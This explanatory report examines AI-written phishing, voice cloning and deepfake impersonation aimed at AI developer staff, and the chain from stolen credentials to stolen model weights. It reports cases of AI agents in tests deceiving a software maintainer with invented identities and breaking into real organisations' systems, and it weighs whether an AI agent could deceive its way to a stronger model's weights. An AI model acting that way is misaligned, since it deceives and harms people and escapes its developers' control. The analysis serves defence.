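# AI-generated phishing, voice cloning and impersonation aimed at employees of AI developers

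## What is the threat, and what would an attacker need to obtain?

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to make someone click a link, log in to a fake site, run a file or hand over a secret. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it more narrowly as an attempt to acquire sensitive data by posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. But a message that persuades someone to run a malicious program can do just as much harm, and security staff usually count it as phishing. Spear phishing is written for one person and uses facts about them, such as a recent conference talk or their manager's name. Voice phishing uses phone calls or voice messages. The caller may use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. On a video call, the caller may appear as a deepfake, which is synthetic audio, images or video showing a real person saying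 or doing something they did not.

Tailoring a phishing message to its recipient used to take a skilled person's time, but language models can now research the recipient and write the email for a few cents. This matters to every company that uses email, and especially to AI developers, whose most valuable property is a set of files. The central question is whether AI-made deception would give an AI agent weaker than a developer's best models a workable way to obtain credentials and then use them to obtain the developer's model. This question is about a developer that uses hardware security keys (small devices that prove identity at login and work only with the genuine site) and tightly restricts access to the model.

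### From a password to a model

Credentials, such as passwords, one-time codes, cryptographic keys and tokens, prove identity to a computer system. Most companies require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone app. After a login, the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that lets the browser act as the user without logging in again. Someone who copies a live session token can often skip both the password and the second proof, so attackers want tokens at least as much as passwords.

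Attackers target an AI developer's employees to reach what their logins protect, and the most valuable target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes computing power, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to the copy. The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and a transfer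 that large is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

Know-how is much more compact than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, chat logs and people's heads, and an employee could explain some of them in a short conversation. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, whereas stolen weights yield one model. But the method is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Weights are usable immediately, which makes them the more natural target for a thief without a research laboratory.

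An attacker might also settle for using a model without having a copy of it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Anthropic was investigating a report of this in April 2026. The company had restricted its Mythos model to 40 large technology firms, and a small group from a private online forum reportedly reached it through a system meant for Anthropic's outside vendors. A developer can watch what intruders do with this kind of access and end it by closing the account, but it can't take back a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers.

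### Whom an attacker would write to

Few employees of an AI developer can access the model weights, but many can access other material useful to an attacker. A researcher typically has the code, experiment notes and internal discussions, sometimes with copies on a personal laptop. Some researchers also need to work with the weights directly. Researchers' accounts tend to lead to further credentials, because people leave keys and tokens in code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, contain an unprotected secret.

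An infrastructure engineer runs the machines that store the models and may be able to change who else has access. That makes the engineer's account more useful to an attacker than a famous scientist's, though the scientist is easier to find.

Recruiters rarely work with models, but their job requires them to open files from strangers, and their accounts hold applicants' details and the names of people on each team. A message from a real recruiter's account would also look ordinary to the next target. A help-desk worker may have no access to research and still be the best person to deceive, because help desks reset passwords and register new devices for colleagues who have lost theirs. An attacker who deceives one help-desk worker can take over another employee's account.

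The field's habits also help an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that AI researchers work in a culture of openness and collaboration, so a technical question from a stranger can pass for ordinary professional interest. Conferences give attackers opportunities to ask such questions. Remote work removes the easiest way to verify an email, which is to ask a nearby colleague whether they sent it.

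### Six links

Between a well-written message and a stolen model there are six things that all have to happen:

1. The message arrives. It gets past the mail filter or the call screening, and the target reads it or picks up.
2. The message deceives a person, who clicks, logs in, runs a file or agrees to a request.
3. The deception yields usable access. The attacker comes away with a working login, a live session token, control of a laptop or a newly registered device, as opposed to a password that is useless without its second proof.
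4. The access reaches something valuable, either directly or by way of further accounts and machines.
5. The material leaves the company. A page of notes can leave in a second, while terabytes of weights need a long transfer over a connection that permits one.
6. Nobody stops it in time.

An attack fails if any of its steps fails. An attacker with an even, independent chance at each of six steps would succeed about once in 64 tries. In real attacks, the chances differ between steps and are not independent, since a better-chosen target improves several of them at once. But the calculation shows why a high rate of deception does not lead to a high rate of theft.

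The 2022 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber shows how an attacker can move from deceiving an employee to controlling company systems. According to RAND, the attacker obtained an employee's credentials by spear phishing and used further deception to get past the authentication app. The credentials gave access to a portal for the company's security software, from which the attacker could run code on other machines. Most of the damage depended on what the employee's login could reach.

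The evidence covers some steps of the attack chain better than others. Researchers who study AI-written phishing mostly measure whether the message deceives anyone, usually by the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. A recipient who clicks has not necessarily given up a password, and a stolen password does not always give the attacker a usable login. Fraud cases document completed thefts, but nearly always of money, as when the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million to a deepfake video call. An employee with authority to make payments can complete such a theft for the criminals with a few bank transfers. Copying a model from a developer that guards it is a different task, and neither click rates nor bank frauds measure an attacker's ability to do it.

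### Criminals, states and AI agents

Criminals want money, or something they can sell or hold to ransom. They don't need to be especially skilled. RAND's 2024 account includes Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members that used spear phishing and similar tricks to get into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. It also includes a phishing service that cost $400 a month and could defeat common multi-factor authentication.

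States are more patient and have other aims. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reported in October that the security company Proofpoint had identified campaigns in which hackers impersonated prominent people to approach US policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. The hackers wanted insight into American AI strategy and regulation, according to Jones (2026), in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*. They targeted policy experts, and impersonated an Anthropic employee because that person was a plausible sender.

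The two RAND reports sort operations into five levels, with enormous differences in resources between them. The lowest level is one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000. A crime syndicate has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state has a hundred specialists, a year and up to $10 million, and the highest priorities of the strongest states get up to $1 billion. An autonomous AI agent does not fit this scale well. Its labour is cheap and it can run many copies of itself at once, but it has no legal cover and cannot send spies to a conference or act physically.

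Agents of this sort have already tried to deceive people. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. However, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and some tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed to have no legitimate solution. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

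Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which no persuasion was needed. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, largely through elementary weaknesses such as poor passwords. The test prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Both cases involve some of the most capable models of their time under unusual conditions. They show that agents can do such things, but not how well a less capable one would do them.

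A weaker agent here means an AI system that acts on its own and is less capable than the best models held by the developer it attacks. While Anthropic kept Mythos to a few dozen firms, for example, an attacker with any lesser model had a weaker agent, even if that model would have looked impressive a year before. An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without its maker's supervision, is an obvious candidate. It might be working for a criminal or a state, or with nobody directing it. In each case, the thief would want a stronger model for the abilities it lacks, perhaps including the ability to carry out harder attacks. The agent would still need somewhere to store terabytes of weights and enough computing power to run them.

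### Two intuitions that cannot both be right

Many people in security regard employees as the weak point, because an attacker needs only one person to mishandle one message or call, and AI has made attempts nearly free. Expert opinion gives this some support. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack) as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, because it exploits human and procedural failures and needs little technical skill.

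The 2026 experts, however, based that rating on the scoring method of RAND's earlier report, which assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences. The method also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. RAND's basic level of defence includes multi-factor authentication, but hardware security keys appear only at the next level up. The experts were therefore rating the early steps of an attack on an ordinary company, not a complete attack on a well-defended one.

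The US cyber agency CISA (2022) wrote that some employee will fall for a phishing email, but that with FIDO, the login standard behind hardware security keys, "the attack will still fail." Even a fooled employee has nothing to give the fake site that would work on the real one. Ordinary multi-factor authentication does not offer this protection. RAND noted that slightly more advanced deception gets past the most common forms. CISA prefers any multi-factor authentication to none, but calls only the phishing-resistant kind the "gold standard."

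CISA's claim is strong for logins to fake sites, but it doesn't cover an employee who runs a malicious file, or a help-desk worker who registers a new key for a stranger who sounds like someone they know. The belief in human weakness also doesn't account for a developer where the deceived person has no way to copy the weights. Which view is closer to the truth at a given company depends on what its staff can give away besides a login, and on how much any one person can access.

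## Do AI-written phishing emails work as well as those of human experts?

AI-written phishing emails worked as well as those of human experts in one well-known test, but in a much larger one at a German university they had less than half the human's click rate. In both tests, emails that a language model had tailored to the recipient did much better than ordinary phishing and cost three or four cents each. The gap between the models and a skilled human seems to depend a good deal on how much work the human puts into each email.

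### An experiment with 101 volunteers

The claim that AI matches experts comes mainly from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), whose results were first released as a preprint in 2024. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities and randomly divided them into four groups. The first group got an ordinary spam email with very little about the recipient, and the second got one written by human experts. For the third, an automated tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email tailored to it. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending.

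The ordinary spam had a click rate of 12%, the experts' email 54%, the fully automated emails 54% and the corrected ones 56%, so human help added little. The researchers changed the wording of about half the emails in the corrected group, and three-quarters of those changes were minor, often just a word or two. Heiding and colleagues judged the tool's profiles accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. In another 8% the tool found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described somebody else.

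These percentages work out to 14 clicks among 26 people for the fully automated emails and 13 among 24 for the experts'. The 95% confidence interval for either figure, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is roughly 35% to 72%. Either method could be 25 percentage points better than the other without contradicting the results. The researchers chose the sample size to detect large effects, and they did find one between the automated emails and ordinary spam, which got 3 clicks among 26 people. But the sample is too small to establish that the automated emails and the experts' work equally well.

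A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received them clicked. That leaves about 5 clicks among the other 13 recipients, or 38%. If the error raised the click rate, the email the experts meant to send did worse than the AI's. With so few recipients, the difference between the two versions could just as well be luck.

The experts and the tool also had different tasks. The experts wrote one email, which Heiding and colleagues call semi-personalised, about a research project broad enough to appeal to people in many fields. The tool wrote a separate email for each recipient and could draw on that person's projects and collaborators. About 40% of the people in the two AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. An expert who had studied each recipient might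 have done better.

The volunteers were probably easier to target than a company's employees. They had given their university and field of work when they signed up, which helped the tool find the right person. The researchers had also told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so a volunteer who opened the link was not fooled in quite the way an employee would be. The link led to a survey, so the study did not test whether volunteers would give away a password.

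### A field test on 7,741 university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave the human writer a fairer chance. They tested the staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training.

The researchers started with only email addresses. Web searches found information about 4,010 of the 7,741 people, so only they could get a personalised email. For 3,310 of them, a chain of language models picked out personal details from up to five web pages, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. For another 100, chosen at random, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one from an earlier training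 exercise and the other written by GPT-4o.

The models' personalised emails drew 330 clicks from 3,310 people (10.0%), while the human expert's drew 24 clicks from the 99 that arrived (24.2%). Each of the generic emails had a click rate of about 4%. So a human with the same sources and seven minutes per target did more than twice as well as the models. The human's rate is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above 10%. A bigger problem is that one person wrote all 100 emails. Another expert might have done much better or worse, and the interval doesn't account for that.

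Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to leave no trace with a commercial provider, so for the personalised emails they used small open-weight models that ran on a single graphics card. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which was modest even then. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. Their 10% result is therefore a useful guide to what an attacker can do with free software and no provider watching, but a poor guide to what the best models can do.

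A week before the first phishing email, staff received a notice about the exercise with a request to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered the click rate. But the university also exempted the test emails from its spam filter, which guaranteed that they would reach the inbox. The exemption may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

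### How much do personal details add?

Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation by a language model "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from their Berlin research institute, BIFOLD, gives the figure as "three times" in the headline and 2.4 times in the text. The 2.4 comes from dividing 10.0% by 4.1%, the click rate for the generic human-written email. The paper also gives a ratio of 2.74, which compares all personalised emails, including the human's, with all generic ones.

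These ratios all compare groups that differ in more than the type of email they received. People with no public information could only get generic emails, and they clicked on them less often than people with public profiles did, perhaps because some of them had stopped using their accounts. Among people with public profiles, generic emails drew 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%. The models' personalised emails drew clicks on 10.4% of those delivered (the published 10.0% is a share of those sent). That makes the personalised emails about 1.8 times as effective, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.5.

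Unexpectedly, the gain from personalization was also smallest for recipients with the most information about them online. Czybik and colleagues divided the targets into three groups by the length of the profile the models had written. People with short profiles clicked on personalized emails 12.7% of the time, those with medium profiles 12.1%, and those with the longest profiles only 6.3%. Generic emails to that last group had a click rate of 5.5%, so the personal details added almost nothing.

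The researchers attribute the halved click rate among people with long profiles to the models, which paraphrased more, strayed further from the person's actual work and used fewer concrete details when given a long profile. This may be right, but the measured differences are slight. The typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% for everybody else, which is weak evidence for such a large effect. Another possibility is that people with a long public record get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them. But they were about as likely as their colleagues to click on a generic email, so they don't seem to have been warier in general.

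A well-known AI researcher has this kind of record, with years of papers, talks and interviews online. The Braunschweig evidence suggests that fame doesn't automatically make someone an easier target for automated systems, at least those built on small models. Stronger models handle long documents much better and might be able to exploit a rich record. The people who clicked most were those with only a little information about them online. Many of the infrastructure engineers and recruiters an attacker would want to reach at an AI developer probably have a similarly small online presence.

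Personal details only help if they are right. In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) tested emails that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote starting from only the recipient's email address. Of 28 students who got a personalised email, 8 clicked, compared with 1 of 28 who got a generic one. The system got five students' names wrong, and none of them clicked. Of the 14 students whose email matched their interests, 7 clicked, compared with 1 of the 14 whose email didn't. The groups were very small, and Maroni did not assign people to them at random. The personalised group had volunteered through courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, while the university's IT department supplied the generic group.

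Maroni's preliminary checks tested how well a machine could identify its target from an email address. The system settled on the right name only about half the time with addresses from personal websites. The right name was among its guesses 91% of the time with internal addresses from the energy company Enron, which followed a regular pattern. Employees of an AI developer are more like the Enron staff, since an attacker already knows the employer and companies commonly build addresses from names. Heiding and colleagues reported 88% accuracy with volunteers who had supplied their own affiliation, and accuracy may be similar for employees of such a company.

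Workers give a similar account of what persuades them. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had GPT-4o write simulated phishing emails for 180 American workers, using facts the workers had provided about their jobs. When the model was given only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 32% of cases. This rose to 43% when it was also given their name, their duties, a coworker and a shared project. Participants found emails convincing when the details fitted their daily routine, and suspicious when the details were vague or wrong, such as a mention of lesson plans to someone who never used them. But everyone in the study knew the emails were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do at work.

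A second rating study is harder to interpret. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had several models write emails based on strangers' Instagram posts, then asked 70 people to rate either these or real phishing emails from an industry database. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. The people who rated the AI emails found them less suspicious than harmless business emails, which averaged 3.11. But none of the raters was the intended recipient, so they could not know whether a personal detail was true. The study also compared the AI emails with criminals' phishing in general, so its results don't show how AI compares with experts.

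### Are the models catching up?

In 2023, phishing emails written by skilled humans worked clearly better than AI-written ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's emails with ones that humans wrote using a set of rules called the V-Triad, in a 2023 test on 112 people. IBM ran a similar contest that year, and the human won that too, SecurityWeek reported. The best-known claim that AI has since overtaken humans is in Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). A red team attacks an organisation with its consent to test its defences. Hoxhunt sells phishing training and sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees.

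| Test | AI-written emails | Skilled human's emails | Ordinary or generic phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| IBM, 2023 | 11% | 14% | – |
| Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Hoxhunt, 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | – |
| Hoxhunt, November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | – |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | – |
| Czybik and colleagues, published 2026 | 10.0% | 24.2% | about 4% |

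AI-written emails gained on human-written ones, but much of the gain came from lower click rates on the human-written emails. Between the two studies that Heiding led, the AI's click rate rose by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the humans' fell by 15 to 25. At Hoxhunt, the AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, and the human red team's had almost halved. Hoxhunt warns against comparing those years directly, because it had replaced a single ChatGPT prompt with an AI agent that it kept refining. Its figures for November 2024 and March 2025 are easier to compare, and the agent's click rate rose by about two-thirds of a percentage point between them.

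Hoxhunt claims that its AI agent was 24% more effective than the human red team. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes that the underlying rates differ by about half a percentage point. The agent also improved attacks that humans had already written, so some of its success came from the work of the people it was compared with. Hoxhunt was advertising the agent as a product.

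Heiding and colleagues have some better evidence of progress. They rated how much correction each of the AI's emails needed, and the share that needed none rose from 25% of the 2023 emails to 71% of the 2024 emails. The researchers were grading their own tool, but they used the same scale for both years.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest model in any of these click tests, came out in 2025. Models have improved so much since then that the human's lead at Braunschweig may well have shrunk or disappeared. But better models may make less difference to phishing than to harder tasks. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini in a simulated campaign inside a professional services firm. If that holds generally, an attacker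 loses very little at this stage of an attack by using a weaker model.

### What a click rate measures

The click rates in the table range from about 2% to 79%, mostly for reasons other than who wrote the emails. Students who have signed up for marketing emails and university staff who have just been warned will behave differently however skilled the writer is. Click rates are useful for comparing emails sent to similar people under the same conditions within one experiment, but they can't predict how many employees of an AI developer would click.

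Security software often opens links to inspect them, which can look like a person clicking. Maroni found four such visits in the logs and excluded them. The experiment had only nine human clicks, so including these visits would have changed the result noticeably.

The larger problem is that an attack can still fail after the click. In a real attack the link leads to a login page or a file, and the target gets another chance to notice that something is wrong. Heiding and colleagues looked for a credible estimate of how often a click makes money for a criminal and found none. They used a figure from marketing instead, where the median website turns 2.35% of its visitors into customers. Industries range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. It is unclear whether people hand over passwords about as readily as they buy things online, and the researchers acknowledge that illegitimate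 business may work differently.

The Utrecht thesis recorded completed actions as well as clicks, while most of the other experiments recorded only clicks. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual, possibly because too much personal detail makes people uneasy. Clicks are an even weaker measure of an attack's success at a developer that uses hardware security keys, because a stolen password may be of no use without the key.

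### What changes when an email costs three cents

Cheap phishing emails can be worth more to an attacker than good ones. Heiding and colleagues estimated the value of an email in ordinary fraud by multiplying $136, an industry estimate of what a successful attack earns, by the click rate and by the share of clicks that lead to a successful attack. If that share is 2.35%, the median conversion rate in marketing, an email that 54% of people click is worth about $1.73. An expert who spends half an hour on it could have earned about $17 at the average American wage, so writing it by hand isn't worth the time. The automated tool needs a minute of human time and five cents per email, including a cent for the sending address. On the same assumptions, an attacker using it makes about $66 an hour more than the average wage.

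The tool took about 260 hours to build, which the researchers priced at $16,120. To earn that back, an attacker would need to write to nearly 10,000 people at the median rate, about 2,800 at the highest rate, or about 46,000 at the lowest. The researchers' estimate that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable is based on the same borrowed marketing figures.

In the Braunschweig study, the human's emails drew clicks at a higher rate than the models' emails, but each click cost more. The models took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of about three cents, or 30 cents per click. The human took seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes per click, which comes to nearly $17 at the American wage and more than a dollar even at the global average of $2.25 an hour. The human needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In that time, a single graphics card could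 have written more than 900 emails, enough for about 90 clicks.

This only works when there are many people to write to. An AI developer has a limited number of employees who can reach anything valuable, and a clumsy email to one of them may alert the others. If an attacker has a human expert spend seven minutes on each of 20 infrastructure engineers, the expert's time costs about $80. That is very little compared with the value of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so the higher click rate is easily worth paying for. Heiding and colleagues leave espionage out of their calculation because its rewards are hard to price.

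Three-cent emails therefore change little for a state that wants a particular engineer's login, because it could always afford a human expert. They matter more to attackers who had no expert, such as a small criminal group or an AI agent working alone. They also make more people worth targeting individually. A contractor or junior recruiter, who would once have received the same message as thousands of others, can now get one about their own work, and another the next month if the first fails.

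### What "rivals human experts" can mean

The claim that AI-written phishing emails work as well as those of human experts is fair in a narrow sense. In one experiment, emails that a 2024 model tailored to each recipient did about as well as a single good email that experts wrote for a mixed audience, but the experiment was too small to show which did better. When a human expert also tailored each message, the expert's emails did much better, though the models in that comparison were much weaker. The gap has very likely narrowed since then, and a current model might well beat a person who has seven minutes per target.

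Professionals spend more than seven minutes on a valuable target, however. The hackers who impersonated an Anthropic employee, for example, made contact first and went after accounts later. None of these experiments included an attack like that, which can involve weeks of preparation and several friendly messages before any link appears. Language models may turn out to be good at such attacks, since keeping up a conversation is much of what they do, but the click rate of a single email doesn't measure that ability.

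## Can people tell a cloned voice or a fake face from the real one?

In most listening tests, people are only somewhat better than chance at telling a cloned voice from a real one, and they also mistake many real recordings for fakes. Researchers know much less about how well people spot fake faces on live video calls. In one experiment with automated phone calls, most participants said they had realised they were talking to a machine, but about half of all participants gave it the secret it asked for. So an employee's ability to hear a fake may matter less than what they do when a caller asks for something sensitive.

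### Making a clone

Cloning software works from a sample of the target's speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the process. One part of the system turns the sample into a compact numerical description of the speaker's voice, a second uses that description to predict how the speaker would sound reading a written text, and a third produces the audio. The target doesn't need to have ever said any of the words. A related method, voice conversion, starts from a recording or live speech by another person and keeps the words but replaces the voice, so an accomplice can talk normally and sound like the target.

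As little as 10 seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The experiments below used between two short recordings and an hour of speech per speaker. Anyone who has given a conference talk or a podcast interview has made plenty of speech public. An infrastructure engineer who has never spoken in public is harder to clone, but an attacker trying to deceive that engineer would probably imitate an executive.

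Faking a face on a live call is harder than faking a recording. Someone who makes a recorded deepfake can take as long as they like and throw away bad attempts. On a live call, the software has to find the caller's face in every frame and replace it with the target's, which at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tested a method that needs only one picture of the target. It took 11 to 12 minutes to process a 10-minute high-definition video, which is slightly too slow for a live call, but according to the paper, a lower resolution should easily solve the problem.

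### Listening tests

The best-known figures come from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people living in the US, then played clips averaging about five seconds to 604 people online. Half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the typical listener still said "same" 83% of the time (rounded to about 80% in the paper). For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

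The other half heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a larger experiment, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 people judged the voices of 100 public figures. They accepted a clone as the real speaker only 59% of the time, a lower rate than in Barrington's experiment, but they accepted a second real recording of the same speaker only 69% of the time. People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners often mistake the difference for a second speaker. Barrington's volunteers recorded answers to a list of prompts, probably in one sitting, which would make their real clips easier to match. In both experiments, listeners accepted clones roughly 85% as often as real recordings.

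People asked whether a voice is human can barely tell good clones from real recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 people in Britain. The listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Generic synthetic voices, which don't imitate anyone in particular, were easier to spot. Another 50 listeners called those human 41% of the time and the real voices 81%. Both experiments used the same real recordings, so listeners were less likely to judge a real voice human when the fakes were better.

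The same effect may help explain the main result of Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. They ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech from 138 synthesis systems, repeating a 2021 study that had 472 people and 13 systems. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real recordings. This could be a wider change in attitudes, or players may have reacted to the better fakes in the game. Some of the real recordings also came from collections that did not exist in 2021.

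The steady accuracy on fakes is also a little misleading, because accuracy depended on which type of system made the fake. Players recognised about 75% of the fakes from one older type but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest systems for an attacker to get.

These results mean that an employee's suspicion is weak evidence that a call is fake. In Barrington's test, listeners suspected 61% of the clones but also 33% of the real voices, so a clone was less than twice as likely to arouse suspicion. If one call in a thousand is fake and an employee judges calls as those listeners did, a call the employee suspects has only about a 1 in 540 chance of being fake. The employee will also doubt more than 300 genuine callers for every fake call received. People are much less suspicious at work than in a test, so they doubt fewer genuine callers but also miss more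 clones.

### Machine detection

Software does considerably better than people. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their players was right 94.5% of the time. It was weakest, at 83.7%, on fakes from systems that generate speech much as a language model generates text, the dominant kind among freely available systems. Its accuracy may be lower in the real world, because detectors tend to do much worse on systems missing from their training data, and this one may have been trained on speech from some of the systems used in the game. Its makers trained it partly on public data, and the game's fakes came largely from public collections.

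Even at 94.5% accuracy, false alarms are a problem because real calls are so much more common than fake ones. If ten of a company's 10,000 calls are clones, a detector that errs equally often on real and cloned voices will catch nine or ten clones and flag about 550 genuine callers. A flagged call may therefore be worth checking, but the flag alone is a poor reason to refuse it. Barrington and colleagues noted in 2024 that most detection techniques worked on recordings, not on calls in progress.

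### Voices the listener knows

Most of these listeners were judging strangers, while an employee may hear their manager's voice every day. The evidence on whether knowing a voice helps is thin and contradictory. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones. In the paper's own test, 28 Spanish speakers judged clips of Spanish celebrities. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, which is not a significant difference.

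Knowing the speaker in real life may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies. In one of them, participants who knew a university professor correctly recognised the professor's cloned voice in only 37% of cases.

Knowing someone can also lead a listener to judge the message instead of the voice. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* describes a listener who thought a speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that the speaker must really be Donald Trump. An employee might similarly accept a brusque request because their manager is always brusque.

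Some evidence suggests that listeners register more than they can report. Claudia Roswandowitz, whose brain-imaging research appears in the University of Zurich's *Deepfake Stimme*, found that the auditory cortex responds differently to deepfake voices than to real ones, and concludes that deepfakes deceive people only partially. But this response protects a company only if the employee acts on it.

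### Faces on live video

*Is this real?* reports that people's accuracy on recorded deepfake videos ranged from 58% to 89% in earlier studies. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people notice a swapped face during a live call. A deepfake call cost Arup about $25 million, so such calls can work, but one case doesn't show how often they do.

Some companies might ask a caller to do something on camera to expose a fake. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested such checks against live face swaps. It was a proof of concept with six people from one broad ethnic group and two face-swapping tools, which is too little to justify relying on any particular check.

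### What people do on the phone

Two small experiments from 2026 brought listening tests closer to a real call. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (*Can You Tell It's AI?*, 2026) played the openings of 16 scam calls to 22 people, who correctly told human from AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. Listeners relied on pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. The experiment also used only two human speakers and two generic synthetic voices, so one or two stilted readers could have lowered the score a lot.

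Gohsen and colleagues had thirty people judge real and cloned newsreaders' voices while distracted by a simple memory task, and their accuracy did not generally fall. But the memory task was much less demanding than deciding whether to help a colleague who is waiting on the line.

An older experiment measured what people gave away. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, a system in which a language model held phone conversations through a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company and gave them a file of fictitious information. ViKing called each person three times. Two calls were harmless, and in the other it asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login or the secretary's social security number. The researchers gave four groups of 60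 increasingly explicit warnings:

| What the participants heard beforehand | Gave up the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Phone scammers have attacked the company before, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

ViKing asked 80 people for a login, and 35 gave it, including 6 of the 20 in the most heavily warned group. An attack call cost about 39 cents, which is roughly ten times as much as a tailored email but still trivial.

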